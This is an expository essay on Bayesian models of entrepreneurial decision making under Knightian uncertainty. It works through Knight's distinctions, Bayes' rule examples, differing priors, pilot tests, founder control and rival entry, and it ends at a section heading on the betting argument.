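# Bayesian models of entrepreneurial decision making under Knightian uncertainty

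## What is Knightian uncertainty, and what is a Bayesian decision maker?

Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which nobody can calculate the probabilities that matter to a decision or estimate them from similar cases. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Betting on roulette involves risk, while launching a new kind of product involves, on most accounts, Knightian uncertainty. Knight believed that entrepreneurs earn profits only because such uncertainty exists.

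A Bayesian decision maker assigns probabilities to uncertain things even when the odds are unknown. She starts with a personal probability, revises it as evidence arrives and picks the option with the best average result. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman behind the rule for revising probabilities. In a research programme called Bayesian entrepreneurship, some economists and management scholars now describe company founders as people who begin with a distinctive belief about what will sell, test it and update it.

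Knightian uncertainty and Bayesian decision making seem at first to conflict, because Knight's entrepreneur acts where probabilities are unavailable, while a Bayesian decision maker starts with them. How serious the conflict is depends on what exactly the entrepreneur lacks under Knightian uncertainty, which Knight's readers have long disagreed about.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight sorted probabilities by how a person could arrive at them. An a priori probability comes from reasoning alone. For example, the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Such cases hardly ever arise in business.

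A statistical probability comes from counting. For example, we can't work out by reasoning alone how many buildings in a region burn down in a year, so we need records. Unlike throws of a die, buildings differ from one another, so insurers sort them into increasingly narrow classes and then adjust for each building's peculiarities. The resulting figure still describes the class, and Knight remarked that nobody would say with confidence that a particular building "really" has a given chance of burning on a particular day.

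The remaining case is the estimate. Knight's example is a manufacturer who is considering enlarging his works. He calculates what he can from the things he can measure, then judges how the project will turn out. Nobody can work out from first principles how likely that judgement is to be wrong. Nobody can find out by counting similar cases either, because the decision is so nearly unique that there are none, or too few to tabulate. A statistical probability is a proportion within a class of cases, and Knight writes that for an estimate there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

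Knight considered the reply that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory could consult the record of other factory extensions. He granted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone who takes a loose enough view of similarity can form a class of extensions and count how many were profitable. But he found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result. The extensions will differ in product, place and date, and each way of drawing the class may give a different proportion. He took more seriously a class made up of one person's own past decisions. People do form opinions about how good their own and other people's judgement is, and Knight thought that an "astounding number" of decisions rest on such opinions, but they do not yield a definite figure. He therefore treated the difference between statistics and estimates as a matter of degree, with life insurance close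 to one end and a wholly unprecedented judgement at the other.

Knight still thought that business people use probabilities, and a Bayesian could agree with nearly all of what he said about those probabilities. A manufacturer forms the best estimate he can, and is likely also to judge how probable it is that the estimate is right. In the next chapter, Knight added that a person with a single decision to make expresses his opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and feels towards it as he would towards any other probability. When only one case is at issue, Knight saw "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty. But the manufacturer still lacks an objective probability, one that somebody else could check against a record.

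### Why only uncertainty leaves a profit

The distinction mattered to Knight because it helped him explain profit. An entrepreneur hires workers and buys materials at prices fixed in advance, and later sells the product at whatever price buyers will pay. Profit is the revenue left after these costs. If everyone knew the future, rivals would bid up the price of labour and materials and undercut one another on the product until costs and revenue were equal. Knight's contribution was to notice that competition would also eliminate profit if people knew only the probability of each outcome.

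Knight borrowed an example from the economist von Mangoldt. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, and no producer can tell which ones will, but the proportion is practically constant. Suppose it is 5 in 100, and a bottle costs €10 to fill. A producer must then fill 100 bottles to sell 95, so each saleable bottle costs about €10.53. Every competitor has the same extra cost, so the price covers it and the bursting causes neither profit nor loss. The owner of one house cannot average out fires in this way, but an insurer with thousands of customers can. If one house in a thousand burns each year and a house is worth €300,000, the owner can replace the risk of losing it with a yearly premium of €300 plus the cost of administration. Knight therefore wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

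Business judgement is harder to pool, and only partly because each decision is unique. Insurers at Lloyd's of London would cover even the risk that a royal coronation might not take place as scheduled, and competent guesses about unrelated matters do tend to average out. Knight pointed to two other difficulties. The averaging shows up only after the fact, and a working life is too short to make much use of it for prediction. Also, the factors that decide the result lie largely inside the person who makes the decision, where an insurer can neither describe nor control them. An owner insured against his own bad judgement would also have less reason to judge well, a problem economists call moral hazard. So the entrepreneur, who has promised the workers a fixed wage and keeps whatever is left, bears the gain or loss from judgement.

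The remainder may be negative. Knight's argument explains why there is a remainder at all, but it does not show that bearing uncertainty pays on average. In *Frank Knight*, a chapter on why the idea never took hold in economics, Bhide adds that "no uncertainty, no profit" does not imply that more uncertainty brings more profit. He also points out that Knight defined uncertainty and profit in ways that nobody can measure, which made the claim hard to test and unattractive to a discipline turning towards mathematical models and statistics.

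### The Bayesian decision maker

A software developer with a steady job is deciding whether to start a company that sells scheduling software to dental clinics. Decision theorists would describe her problem in terms of acts, states and consequences. Her acts are the things she can do, which are to found the company or stay in her job. The states are the ways the world might turn out that matter to her choice, and together they form the state space. In the simplest version, there are two states, one in which enough clinics want the software and one in which too few do. A consequence is what she gets from a given act in a given state. Suppose founding the company brings her €300,000 if enough clinics want the software and costs her €100,000 if too few do, both measured against staying in her job, which counts as zero.

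The entrepreneur also needs a probability for each state, and there is no record of identical ventures to take it from. The probability is therefore personal, a measure of how strongly she believes the state will occur. Westgren and Holmes (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Beliefs and Agency under Knightian Uncertainty*, explain that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in the 1920s how to measure such beliefs by the bets a person will accept. For example, going to the station is a bet that a train will run, and someone who believed this too weakly would stay at home.

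Two people may hold different personal probabilities without either being irrational, but Ramsey required each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Suppose the developer gave 0.7 to success and 0.5 to failure. She would think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a euro if the company succeeds, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a euro if it fails. If she bought both, she would spend €1.20 and collect €1 whether the company succeeded or failed.

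With these pieces she can calculate the expected utility of each act. Utility is a number for how much she values a consequence, and in this example it equals the money. She multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. If she gives strong demand a probability of 0.2, founding the company is worth 0.2 × 300,000 − 0.8 × 100,000, or −€20,000, so she keeps her job. She would found the company if she gave strong demand a probability above 0.25. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this way of choosing into a full theory, known as subjective expected utility. In it, a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility under a single set of personal probabilities.

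The developer might run a trial before she decides. Her probability before seeing the result is her prior, and her probability afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior = (prior × chance of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the evidence)

Suppose she offers the software to ten clinics and counts the trial as a success if three of them pay. She thinks a success has a chance of 0.6 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The trial succeeds, and her new probability of strong demand is

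(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

Founding the company is now worth about €71,000 to her, and she resigns from her job. Had the trial failed, the same rule would have lowered her probability from 0.2 to about 0.11.

Besides the prior of 0.2 for strong demand, she had to supply the probability of a successful trial, 0.6 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. These figures are also personal judgements, since nobody has a record of trials of this particular software. Strictly speaking, her list has four states, one for each pairing of demand with a trial result, and she started with a probability for each: 0.12 for strong demand and a successful trial, 0.08 for strong demand and a failed trial, 0.16 for weak demand and a successful trial, and 0.64 for weak demand and a failed trial. When the trial succeeded, she ruled out the two states with a failed trial and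 scaled up the probabilities of the other two so that they summed to one.

Bayesian updating shifts probability among states already on the list, but it cannot add a new one. If the developer never considered that a large supplier of dental equipment might give away similar software, no trial result will raise her probability of that event, because she never assigned it one.

### Three things Knightian uncertainty might mean

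On the most common reading of Knightian uncertainty, the decision maker knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The developer knows that clinics will either want her software or not, but has no basis for estimating how likely each outcome is. Economists call this milder form of Knightian uncertainty ambiguity. It fits Knight's own statement that people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases under risk, but not under uncertainty. It is also the reading that Bayesians find easiest to dismiss. Bhide quotes Milton Friedman, a former student of Knight's, who wrote in his 1962 textbook that he did not believe the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, since we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Kenneth Arrow also doubted that economists gained much from the distinction. Savage's axioms and Daniel Ellsberg's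 urn experiments made precise the separate question of whether a rational person must always have such a probability.

Another possibility is that the list of states is incomplete. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that this is what Knight had in mind. They point to his description of an economy without profit, in which people know all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each. People need the list before they can assign the probabilities. A fire insurer and a homeowner can write a contract because they share the categories "house burns down" and "house doesn't burn down". If nobody has thought of the categories yet, no one can write such a contract. Decision theorists use the term unawareness for this deeper form of uncertainty, in which some relevant states or actions have not occurred to the decision maker. Friedman's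 reply that people can give numbers to conceivable events has much less force here, because it doesn't cover events that nobody has conceived.

The last reading concerns the world more than the person. The future may be open, with no fact yet about whether the clinics will want the software. Management scholars who hold that entrepreneurs create opportunities rather than find them often take a similar view. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, quote Sharon Alvarez and Jay Barney, who wrote in 2007 that where entrepreneurs form an opportunity by their own actions, the information needed to turn uncertainty into risk "does not yet exist". If so, the founder could not get that information from any amount of market research.

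An open future does not by itself rule out probabilities. Knight thought the fall of a die might be undetermined in this sense, yet he gave it the firmest kind of probability. But an open future can cause two problems for a Bayesian. First, people's actions may produce results that nobody could have listed beforehand, which again leaves the state space incomplete. Second, the probability may depend on what the founder does next. For example, whether dental clinics want the software may depend on how well the developer persuades the first few. If so, her trial is partly an attempt to change demand as well as a way to measure it. The simple calculation above assumed that her actions don't affect demand.

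### What did Knight himself mean?

Knight moved on to other work and left his interpreters to argue over what he meant. Even sympathetic readers find the book hard to read, but it has grown more popular. Townsend and colleagues report that other authors cited it about 100 times a year between 1985 and 1997, and more than 9,640 times in total from 2018 to 2023.

LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, rejected the textbook view that Knight denied that people facing uncertainty have probabilities. They argued that he assumed, as modern economists do, that people act as if they had personal probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" to mean a situation in which insurance markets collapse. Moral hazard can cause this, and so can adverse selection, the tendency of people with the highest risks to be the most eager to buy insurance. If they are right, Knight and the Bayesians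 hardly conflict, because the developer can have a good prior and her only problem is that she cannot sell her risk.

What Knight wrote about the manufacturer strongly supports the first half of their case. The second half fits his remark that uniqueness alone does not stop insurers from covering business risks. But he also described the typical business risk as uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable", which makes the collapse of insurance a result of uncertainty rather than uncertainty itself.

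Langlois and Cosgel object that moral hazard and adverse selection can occur without the kind of uncertainty Knight cared about. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, but everybody agrees that bad cars exist and what makes a car bad. To explain how Knight could accept personal probabilities and still mean something deeper, they cite his claim that a business person both makes an estimate and judges how good it is. They suggest that the estimate is a qualitative sketch of what might happen, and that probabilities enter only when the business person judges its worth.

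This reading is ingenious, but it strains the text. Knight added a few lines later that the original estimate "may be a probability judgment" itself. In his examples, the "instances" that he could not classify are whole cases (throws of a die, buildings, factory extensions), not the different outcomes possible within one case. A manufacturer may know that his extension will either be profitable or not, and still have no class of similar extensions to count. Knight did recognise possibilities that nobody has listed, since he mentions occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call them errors of judgement. But he includes them "for completeness", as a sixth item, and his central example is about missing probabilities.

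Townsend and colleagues read Knight's archived drafts and student notes as well as the book. They conclude that he combined three ideas: the world is really undetermined, people know only part of it, and they act on subjective beliefs. His logic professor at Cornell, James Creighton, had taught that chance is only a name for our ignorance of causes. Knight came to reject this view, and his supervisor, Allyn Young, congratulated him for doing so in the margin of a late draft. The evidence that Knight rejected it is good, because the printed book also calls the ignorance theory "inadequate and untenable".

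Townsend and colleagues are less convincing on estimates, which they classify as intuitive reasoning about what is possible or impossible, without probabilities. But Knight wrote that people's judgment of an opinion's worth has the same form as a probability, a proper fraction. Young objected to that sentence for a different reason. He wrote "Nonsense!" beside it because he thought opinions in business are rarely a matter of heads or tails and look more like a "probability field", which a statistician today would call a distribution over many outcomes. His correction would have made the passage more Bayesian, but Knight left the sentence as it was. Townsend and colleagues concede that Knight never defined an estimate precisely.

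Westgren and Holmes use Ramsey's work to interpret Knight and set aside the boundary between risk and uncertainty. In their account, the type of uncertainty does not determine whether an entrepreneur goes ahead. She considers how strongly she believes in the venture, how confident she is in that belief, what it would cost to reduce the uncertainty inside the firm or through outside institutions such as insurance, and what she stands to gain by acting.

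Of the interpretations that give uncertainty a role beyond insurance, this one is the easiest for a Bayesian to accept, but a person's confidence in an estimate is awkward to fit in. Two founders may both give a probability of 0.4, one after interviewing a hundred clinics and the other after interviewing none. A Bayesian can answer that new evidence will change their estimates by different amounts. Knight thought the difference matters even before new evidence arrives. He wrote that what a person does depends as much on his confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. If he was right, a single probability leaves out something that affects the decision.

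Researchers still disagree about what "Knightian uncertainty" means. Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research*, reviewed 238 articles from the past 60 years in seven disciplines. They found considerable agreement about the term within disciplines but almost none between them. An earlier review, *Uncertainty, knowledge problems, and entrepreneurial action*, lists conflicting definitions and circular measures among the field's problems. When an economist offers a model of Knightian uncertainty and a management scholar replies that nobody can model it, they may be using the term for different things.

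A Bayesian founder needs a state space, which lists the possible states of the world, and a prior, which assigns probabilities to them. Under Knightian uncertainty she may lack the prior, because nothing she knows singles out one set of probabilities. Or she may lack the state space, because the event that will determine whether her company survives is one nobody has thought of, or one that will become possible only through what she and others do next. Whatever Knight himself meant, we can ask whether the Bayesian model can still describe her in either situation, and whether it can give her good advice.

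## How does the Bayesian model of an entrepreneur work?

*Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, edited by Agrawal, Camuffo and colleagues (MIT Press, 2026), is the main reference work on the subject. In the basic model, founders can list the possible outcomes of their venture and lack only the probabilities, so they use their own estimates. After testing the idea, they invest, change course or stop.

### The three pillars

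In *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (2025), Joshua Gans names three core ideas of the Bayesian approach: people hold different beliefs about the same opportunity, entrepreneurs hold stronger priors than other people, and they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

One of the volume's examples is Zappos, an online shoe shop. Its founder, Nick Swinmurn, was frustrated that he could not find a website with a good selection of shoes. He asked local shoe shops whether he could photograph their stock, rather than raising money for warehouses and looking for distribution partners, as Eric Ries recounts in a passage of *The Lean Startup* quoted in Rise With Drew's *Should we avoid just do it entrepreneurship*. He put the photographs online and promised the shops he would buy the shoes at full price if a customer ordered them. He could hardly make money like this, but he could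 find out whether people would buy shoes online.

In *Entrepreneurs*, a chapter written for the same volume, Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2024) summarise the editors' view that Swinmurn's optimism about a business model others dismissed drove him to experiment with it. Someone who thought online shoe sales were hopeless would have had no reason to photograph shoes. Åstebro and colleagues are not sure that his belief explains what he did. Swinmurn may have differed from other people in his attitude to ambiguity, his rules of thumb or the experiences he drew on, and an observer who sees only that he went ahead cannot tell these explanations apart. Zappos is therefore a good illustration of the model but weak evidence for it, partly because we also hear much less about founders who were just as sure of ideas that failed.

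Novelli (2026) breaks the process into steps in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making as Bayesian Learning*. A founder develops a theory of value, which is her causal account of how the venture would create and capture value, and judges how likely it is to be right. She then derives hypotheses from the theory, collects evidence on them and evaluates the result. Swinmurn's theory might have been that shoppers want a wider selection than any local shop can stock, and one hypothesis would be that strangers will order from a photograph.

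Novelli compares the theory and hypotheses to a prior, the evidence to a likelihood (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and the evaluation to a posterior. The second comparison is loose, because a founder cannot get the likelihood from the evidence alone. Like the software developer with her trial, she has to judge how many orders she would have received if her theory were wrong.

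### Why differing priors are unusual in economics

Economists are used to people disagreeing because they have different information, but most of their models assume a common prior, meaning that people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. In Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that people can easily disagree if they have different priors, but can hardly justify disagreeing if they share one.

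Suppose a founder gives her venture a 40% chance of success, and an investor gives it 10%. If they share a prior, each should infer that the other has seen different evidence, so the investor should raise his estimate and the founder should lower hers. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors if each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

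Bayesian entrepreneurship drops the assumption of a common prior. The investor can hear the founder's estimate of 40%, accept that she is honest and sensible, and still keep their own estimate at 10%. Alvarez and Parker (2009), in *Emerging Firms and the Allocation of Control Rights*, compare such people to a theist and an atheist, neither of whom changes their mind on learning what the other believes. Strategic behaviour can still be modelled mathematically without a common prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026), for example, the usual notion of equilibrium is still well defined when the players' beliefs could not have come from any common prior.

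Disagreement also helps explain where profit could come from. Knight argued that rivals who know the same probabilities will compete profits away. But if most people wrongly dismiss an idea, the few who believe in it can hire workers and buy materials before others bid up the price. Gius (2025), in *Essays on Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, found some support for this in venture competitions. Start-ups that judges disagreed about more tended to do better later, especially if they were distinctive.

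The drawback is that the model can explain any decision to start a company if the economist is free to choose the founder's prior. The economist can always infer from her decision that she thought success was likely enough. The model rules something out only when someone measures her belief or observes how it changes with evidence. Dinlersoz and Ma (2026) took a step toward this in *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* by comparing business applicants' expectations with their outcomes. They could explain the pattern of errors with a simple model in which applicants have different priors, learn, and decide whether to go ahead.

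Whether differing priors are rational may depend on where they come from. If the founder learned she was optimistic only because she was born cheerful, she would have some reason to trust her optimism less. If her optimism comes from years in the trade, she has information the investor lacks, and a model with a common prior could describe them both. It's hard to know which is true, because people can rarely list the experiences behind a hunch.

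### A venture and a pilot

For example, a venture might cost €1 million and return €4 million if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. Someone who gives strong demand a probability p expects a profit of €(4p − 1) million, so the venture breaks even at p = 0.25. A founder with a prior of 0.40 expects to make €0.6 million, while an investor with a prior of 0.10 expects to lose €0.6 million.

Before anyone commits the money, the founder can run a pilot. Everyone agrees that it will succeed with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.3 if demand is weak. The founder therefore puts the probability of success at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. If the pilot succeeds, her probability of strong demand rises to 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. If it fails, her probability of strong demand falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.16, which is below the break-even point, so she gives up.

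The pilot is worth the difference between her expected profit with it and without it. With the pilot, she invests half the time and expects to make 4 × 0.64 − 1 = €1.56 million when she does, for an average of €0.78 million. Without it, she invests anyway and expects €0.6 million. So she should pay up to €0.18 million for the pilot. All of this value comes from the case in which the pilot fails, because she then avoids a venture on which she would expect to lose €0.36 million. *Managing the Entrepreneur's Miracle Budget* (Gans, 2026) similarly advises starting with cheap tests that have a high chance of killing the project.

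If the same pilot succeeds, the investor's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23, which is still too low for him to invest. Since he would stay out whatever the result, the pilot is worth nothing to him. A second success would raise his probability to 0.44, assuming the two pilots are independent given the state of demand. The table also includes an enthusiast with a prior of 0.60.

| | Prior | After one failure | After one success | After two successes | Value of one pilot |
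|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.44 | nothing |
| Founder | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | €0.18 million |
| Enthusiast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.91 | nothing |

The pilot is worthless to the enthusiast as well, because he would invest even after a failure. With these figures, a single pilot is worth paying for only if the founder's prior lies between about 0.11 and 0.54, and it is worth most at 0.25, where the founder is indifferent between investing and not investing. This creates some tension between two of the pillars. A strong prior gives a founder a reason to look into an idea that others ignore, but if it is strong enough, she has no reason to test the idea before she spends the money.

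The example also shows why raising money is difficult. Nanda (2024) writes in *Priors, Experiments, Learning and Persuasion in (Bayesian) Entrepreneurial Finance* that founders typically have to convince investors, however strongly they themselves believe in the idea. One successful pilot is enough for the founder here, but it would not persuade an investor whose prior is 0.10. A plan to run a second pilot if the first succeeds is worth up to €0.11 million to that investor, before subtracting the cost of the pilots.

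The founder and the investor may still both look forward to the pilot. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, under fairly standard conditions, a Bayesian expects better evidence to bring someone with a different prior closer to her own view. The founder gives the pilot an even chance of success, so she expects the investor's probability to rise from 0.10 to 0.13 on average, although she thinks the pilot is just as likely to lower it as to raise it. The investor gives the pilot a 35% chance of success and expects the founder's probability to fall from 0.40 to 0.33 on average.

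### Optimism and concentration

The claim that entrepreneurs have "stronger" priors could mean two things. A founder may be more optimistic, giving success a higher probability than other people do. Or she may hold her estimate more firmly, so that it takes more evidence to change her mind, which statisticians call having a more concentrated prior. Åstebro and colleagues take the claim to be about optimism, while Alvarez and Parker use "strong" to mean concentrated and complain that the entrepreneurship literature often confuses the two.

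Suppose two founders are estimating what share of customers will buy a product. Each describes her belief with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown proportion. Its two parameters work like counts of the sales and refusals she has already seen. The first founder's prior is Beta(8,12), as if she had seen 8 of 20 customers buy. The second founder's prior is Beta(2,3), as if she had seen 2 of 5 buy. Both expect 40% of customers to buy, so neither is more optimistic.

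They then offer the product to ten people and make one sale. Each adds the sale to the first count and the nine refusals to the second. The first founder now has 9 sales out of 30 and expects 30% of customers to buy. The second has 3 out of 15 and expects 20%. If the company needs a quarter of customers to buy, the first founder carries on and the second gives up. An optimist can also be easy to persuade. Someone who starts with Beta(4,1) expects 80% of customers to buy, but only 33% after the same ten trials.

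The same thing seems to happen outside business. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) cites a study in which the only people who updated on new information were those who said they were at least somewhat unsure of their prior.

However, concentration doesn't matter in the pilot example, where the founder is asking a yes-or-no question about demand. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains why. Suppose the founder can't decide whether her prior should be 0.2 or 0.6, and gives each figure half the weight. A successful pilot would raise the 0.2 to 0.4 and the 0.6 to 0.8. But success was also more likely under the higher figure, so she should now raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.6. Her new average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64, the same as if she had started from 0.40. If she forgot to adjust the weights, she would get only 0.60, and would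 learn too little from the pilot.

This limits the Bayesian's answer to Knight's point about confidence. The founders with Beta(8,12) and Beta(2,3) may disagree about whether more research is worth paying for, but they would accept the same odds if they had to bet on the next customer today, because both distributions have a mean of 0.4.

### Two founders and one company

Alvarez and Parker apply these ideas to who ends up running a new company. They start from incomplete contract theory. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so someone must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under the theory, that right goes to the person who has the most to gain from the venture. Alvarez and Parker point out that founders often have to assign it before anyone knows who that person is.

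In the model, two founders, A and B, each have one experience in the market per period, such as a meeting with a customer. Both learn from both experiences, but each founder's productivity changes only with their own, rising if the experience went well and falling if it went badly. Early experiences affect productivity more than later ones. All the experiences come from a single distribution whose average value the founders may not know. After each period, the founders can share control and split the proceeds equally, or one can buy the other out. The founder who leaves wants compensation for their expected share of the proceeds, plus a "vanity bonus" for giving up power and status.

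A buys out B if

(A's productivity − average productivity of the two) + ½ × w × (A's estimate of the market − B's estimate) > vanity bonus,

where w is the weight of the next experience. The first term measures how much better A is at the job. The second measures how much more optimistic A is. An optimist expects the company to earn more, so he is willing to pay a price that a pessimist is happy to accept. Alvarez and Parker describe this as belief in one's own ability, but in the formula the two estimates concern the market that both founders face.

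Alvarez and Parker define risk as the case in which both founders know the true distribution. Their beliefs are then identical and never change, the second term disappears, and only the more productive founder can take sole control. Under Knightian uncertainty, the founders don't know the distribution, and each has a prior that may differ from the other's and from the truth. They therefore lack objective probabilities but always have personal ones. Alvarez and Parker say that they follow LeRoy and Singell's interpretation of Knight, and they set aside the case in which founders don't know the possible outcomes.

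Under uncertainty, the less able founder may take control because he is more optimistic. In one of Alvarez and Parker's numerical examples, the true average is 2, but founder A is certain that it is 0 and founder B is certain that it is 4.5. A is clearly more productive in the first two periods and would take control if they agreed about the market, but they share control instead. In the third period, B takes control although A is still very slightly more productive. Because both founders are certain, later events cannot change their estimates. Alvarez and Parker call such priors dogmatic and conclude that they generally lower a company's output in the long run, unless the abler founder is also optimistic enough to take control at once.

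If the founders have any doubt, their estimates eventually converge on the truth, but this may happen too late for the company. In another example, A begins with an estimate of 6.8 and is very sure of it, with a variance (the spread of a belief) of 0.1. The first period's experiences lower A's estimate only to about 5.9. B is more productive from the third period but does not gain control until the fifth.

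Less confident founders learn much faster. In another example, A starts at −5 with a variance of 2, and B starts at an implausible 20 with a variance of 10. After one period, their estimates are about 0 and 2.2. Founders with wrong beliefs therefore do less harm if they know very little and realise it, which is the paper's most surprising result. They soon agree on who should run the company, while founders with just enough information to feel sure can stay wrong for years. Strong, correct beliefs would be better still. The result depends on the founders interpreting the evidence in the same way. If A thought a good customer meeting meant a lot and B thought it meant nothing, their estimates would not converge so quickly.

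Alvarez and Parker, drawing on the management scholar Michael Ryall, warn that people's beliefs can determine what evidence they see. In the example, sailors who believe that the earth is flat stay close to the shore so that they won't fall off the edge. Even if they update perfectly on everything they see, they never see anything that would prove them wrong. The logic is sound, though the history is doubtful, since educated Europeans had known for centuries that the earth was round.

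This cannot happen in Alvarez and Parker's own model, where both founders receive evidence every period whatever they believe. They suggest that it could happen if founders chose their investments, as in the pilot example. The investor with a prior of 0.10 won't pay for a pilot. If everyone shared his prior, nobody would run one, and strong demand would go undiscovered. An optimist may waste money, but she also produces evidence that sceptics would never have paid for. In *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) model people who experiment and find that optimism raises total output but also makes people more unequal.

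### Searching for a strategy

Founders can usually pursue an idea in several ways. In *Multiple paths to value*, Gans and Stern describe several American entrepreneurs who decided in the late 1990s to sell groceries online and deliver them to people's homes, but chose different strategies. Webvan, for example, tried to disrupt the supermarkets instead of cooperating with them.

When a strategy fails, the founder doesn't know whether the idea was bad or only the strategy. In *Enabling Entrepreneurial Choice*, Agrawal, Gans and Stern (2020) argue that she can find out only by exploring more than one strategy. She then has to decide when to try another strategy, and when to stop or return to one she has already tried.

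*Theory-Driven Entrepreneurial Search* (Chavda, Gans and Stern, 2024) shows that a founder who is testing a theory should behave differently from the searcher in the simplest economic models of search. The founder may continue to search after finding a relatively good strategy, and may return to an earlier strategy after finding a relatively poor one. In the simplest models, the searcher knows the chances of finding something better. She stops as soon as she finds an option that meets her minimum standard, and she never goes back to an option she passed over, because it still falls short of that standard.

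An invented example shows how both can make sense. A founder believes her theory has a 0.3 probability of being right, and it costs her €1 million to find out what a strategy is worth. If the theory is right, a strategy based on it is worth €10 million with probability 0.4, €4 million with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.1. If the theory is wrong, such a strategy is worth €4 million with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8.

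Her first strategy turns out to be worth €4 million. This result is more likely if her theory is right, so her probability that it is right rises from 0.3 to about 0.52. Another attempt is now worth about €1.24 million, more than it costs, so she continues to search. If she had not updated her probability, the chance that the next strategy is worth €10 million would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A 12% chance of gaining another €6 million is worth only €0.72 million, less than the cost of trying, so she would stop.

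If the next strategy turns out to be worthless, her probability that the theory is right falls to about 0.12, and another attempt is worth less than €0.3 million. She therefore stops searching and goes back to the first strategy. Going back isn't indecisive, because she had good reason to expect something better when she left the first strategy, and after the second result she no longer does.

Chavda and colleagues report that this behaviour matches examples of successful entrepreneurs, and suggest that researchers could use it to identify skilled ones. But the examples show only that the behaviour is possible, since a founder might also return to an earlier plan because she ran out of money. She can also only go back if the earlier strategy is still available. Gans and Stern stress that trying a strategy usually requires some commitment, which closes off others. Once Webvan had set out to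 disrupt the supermarkets, for example, it could not easily work with them instead. Gans and Stern recommend testing two strategies and then choosing one.

### When rivals may share the belief

The founder's decision about the €1 million venture changes if a rival might also enter, in which case each would get half of the €4 million. If she is sure that no rival will enter, she should go ahead when her probability of strong demand is above 0.25, but this threshold rises to 0.5 if she is sure that one will. With her prior of 0.40, she should enter only if she thinks the chance of a rival is below 75%. She therefore needs to estimate what her rivals believe as well as how likely strong demand is.

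*Belief Dispersion and Entrepreneurial Entry* (Gans, 2026) studies founders who know only the range of views that their rivals might hold. In equilibrium, a founder enters if her conviction exceeds a threshold that depends on how optimistic she expects her rivals to be. Optimism has little value if everyone shares it. A founder gains most from a correct belief that she expects her rivals not to share.

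More disagreement can encourage or discourage a founder from entering, because a wider range of opinion includes both rivals who dismiss the idea and rivals who are keener on it than she is. Gans finds that her decision depends on her conviction and the cost of entry. She may enter at every level of disagreement, at none, or only at moderate levels. Start-ups may therefore be most common where opinions differ moderately.

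If founders can wait, each month in which no rival appears suggests that the others are less enthusiastic than the founder feared, so she may eventually enter even if a wide range of opinion deterred her at first. She can treat her rivals' absence simply as good news about competition if she attributes it to their different priors. If she shared a prior with them, she would have to wonder whether they knew something she didn't, and would take their absence as bad news about demand.

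A rival also complicates testing, because evidence is worth more to the founder when only she sees it. Suppose a rival has a prior of 0.30 and expects the founder to enter. He would have to share the market, so he needs a probability above 0.5 to enter, and he stays out. The founder's pilot then succeeds, which raises her probability to 0.64. If only she knows the result, she expects to make €1.56 million. If the rival also hears about it, his probability rises to 0.53 and he enters, which cuts her expected profit to €0.28 million.

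A public success attracts customers, investors and suppliers as well as rivals, so founders can't keep everything secret. In *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, the founder chooses how visible each test is, and a rival decides whether to enter before the launch. If one public success would not bring the rival in but more would, the founder may do best to run her first test in public and the next one quietly.

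## Does rationality require a single probability for every event?

Many economists believe that a rational person has a probability for every event that matters to her decision, even without past records to base it on. If so, a founder can always form a prior, and Knightian uncertainty, in the sense of missing probabilities, doesn't prevent her from using the Bayesian model. There are two main arguments for this view. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people with inconsistent probabilities can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Leonard Savage later derived probabilities from rules for rational choice.

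### The betting argument

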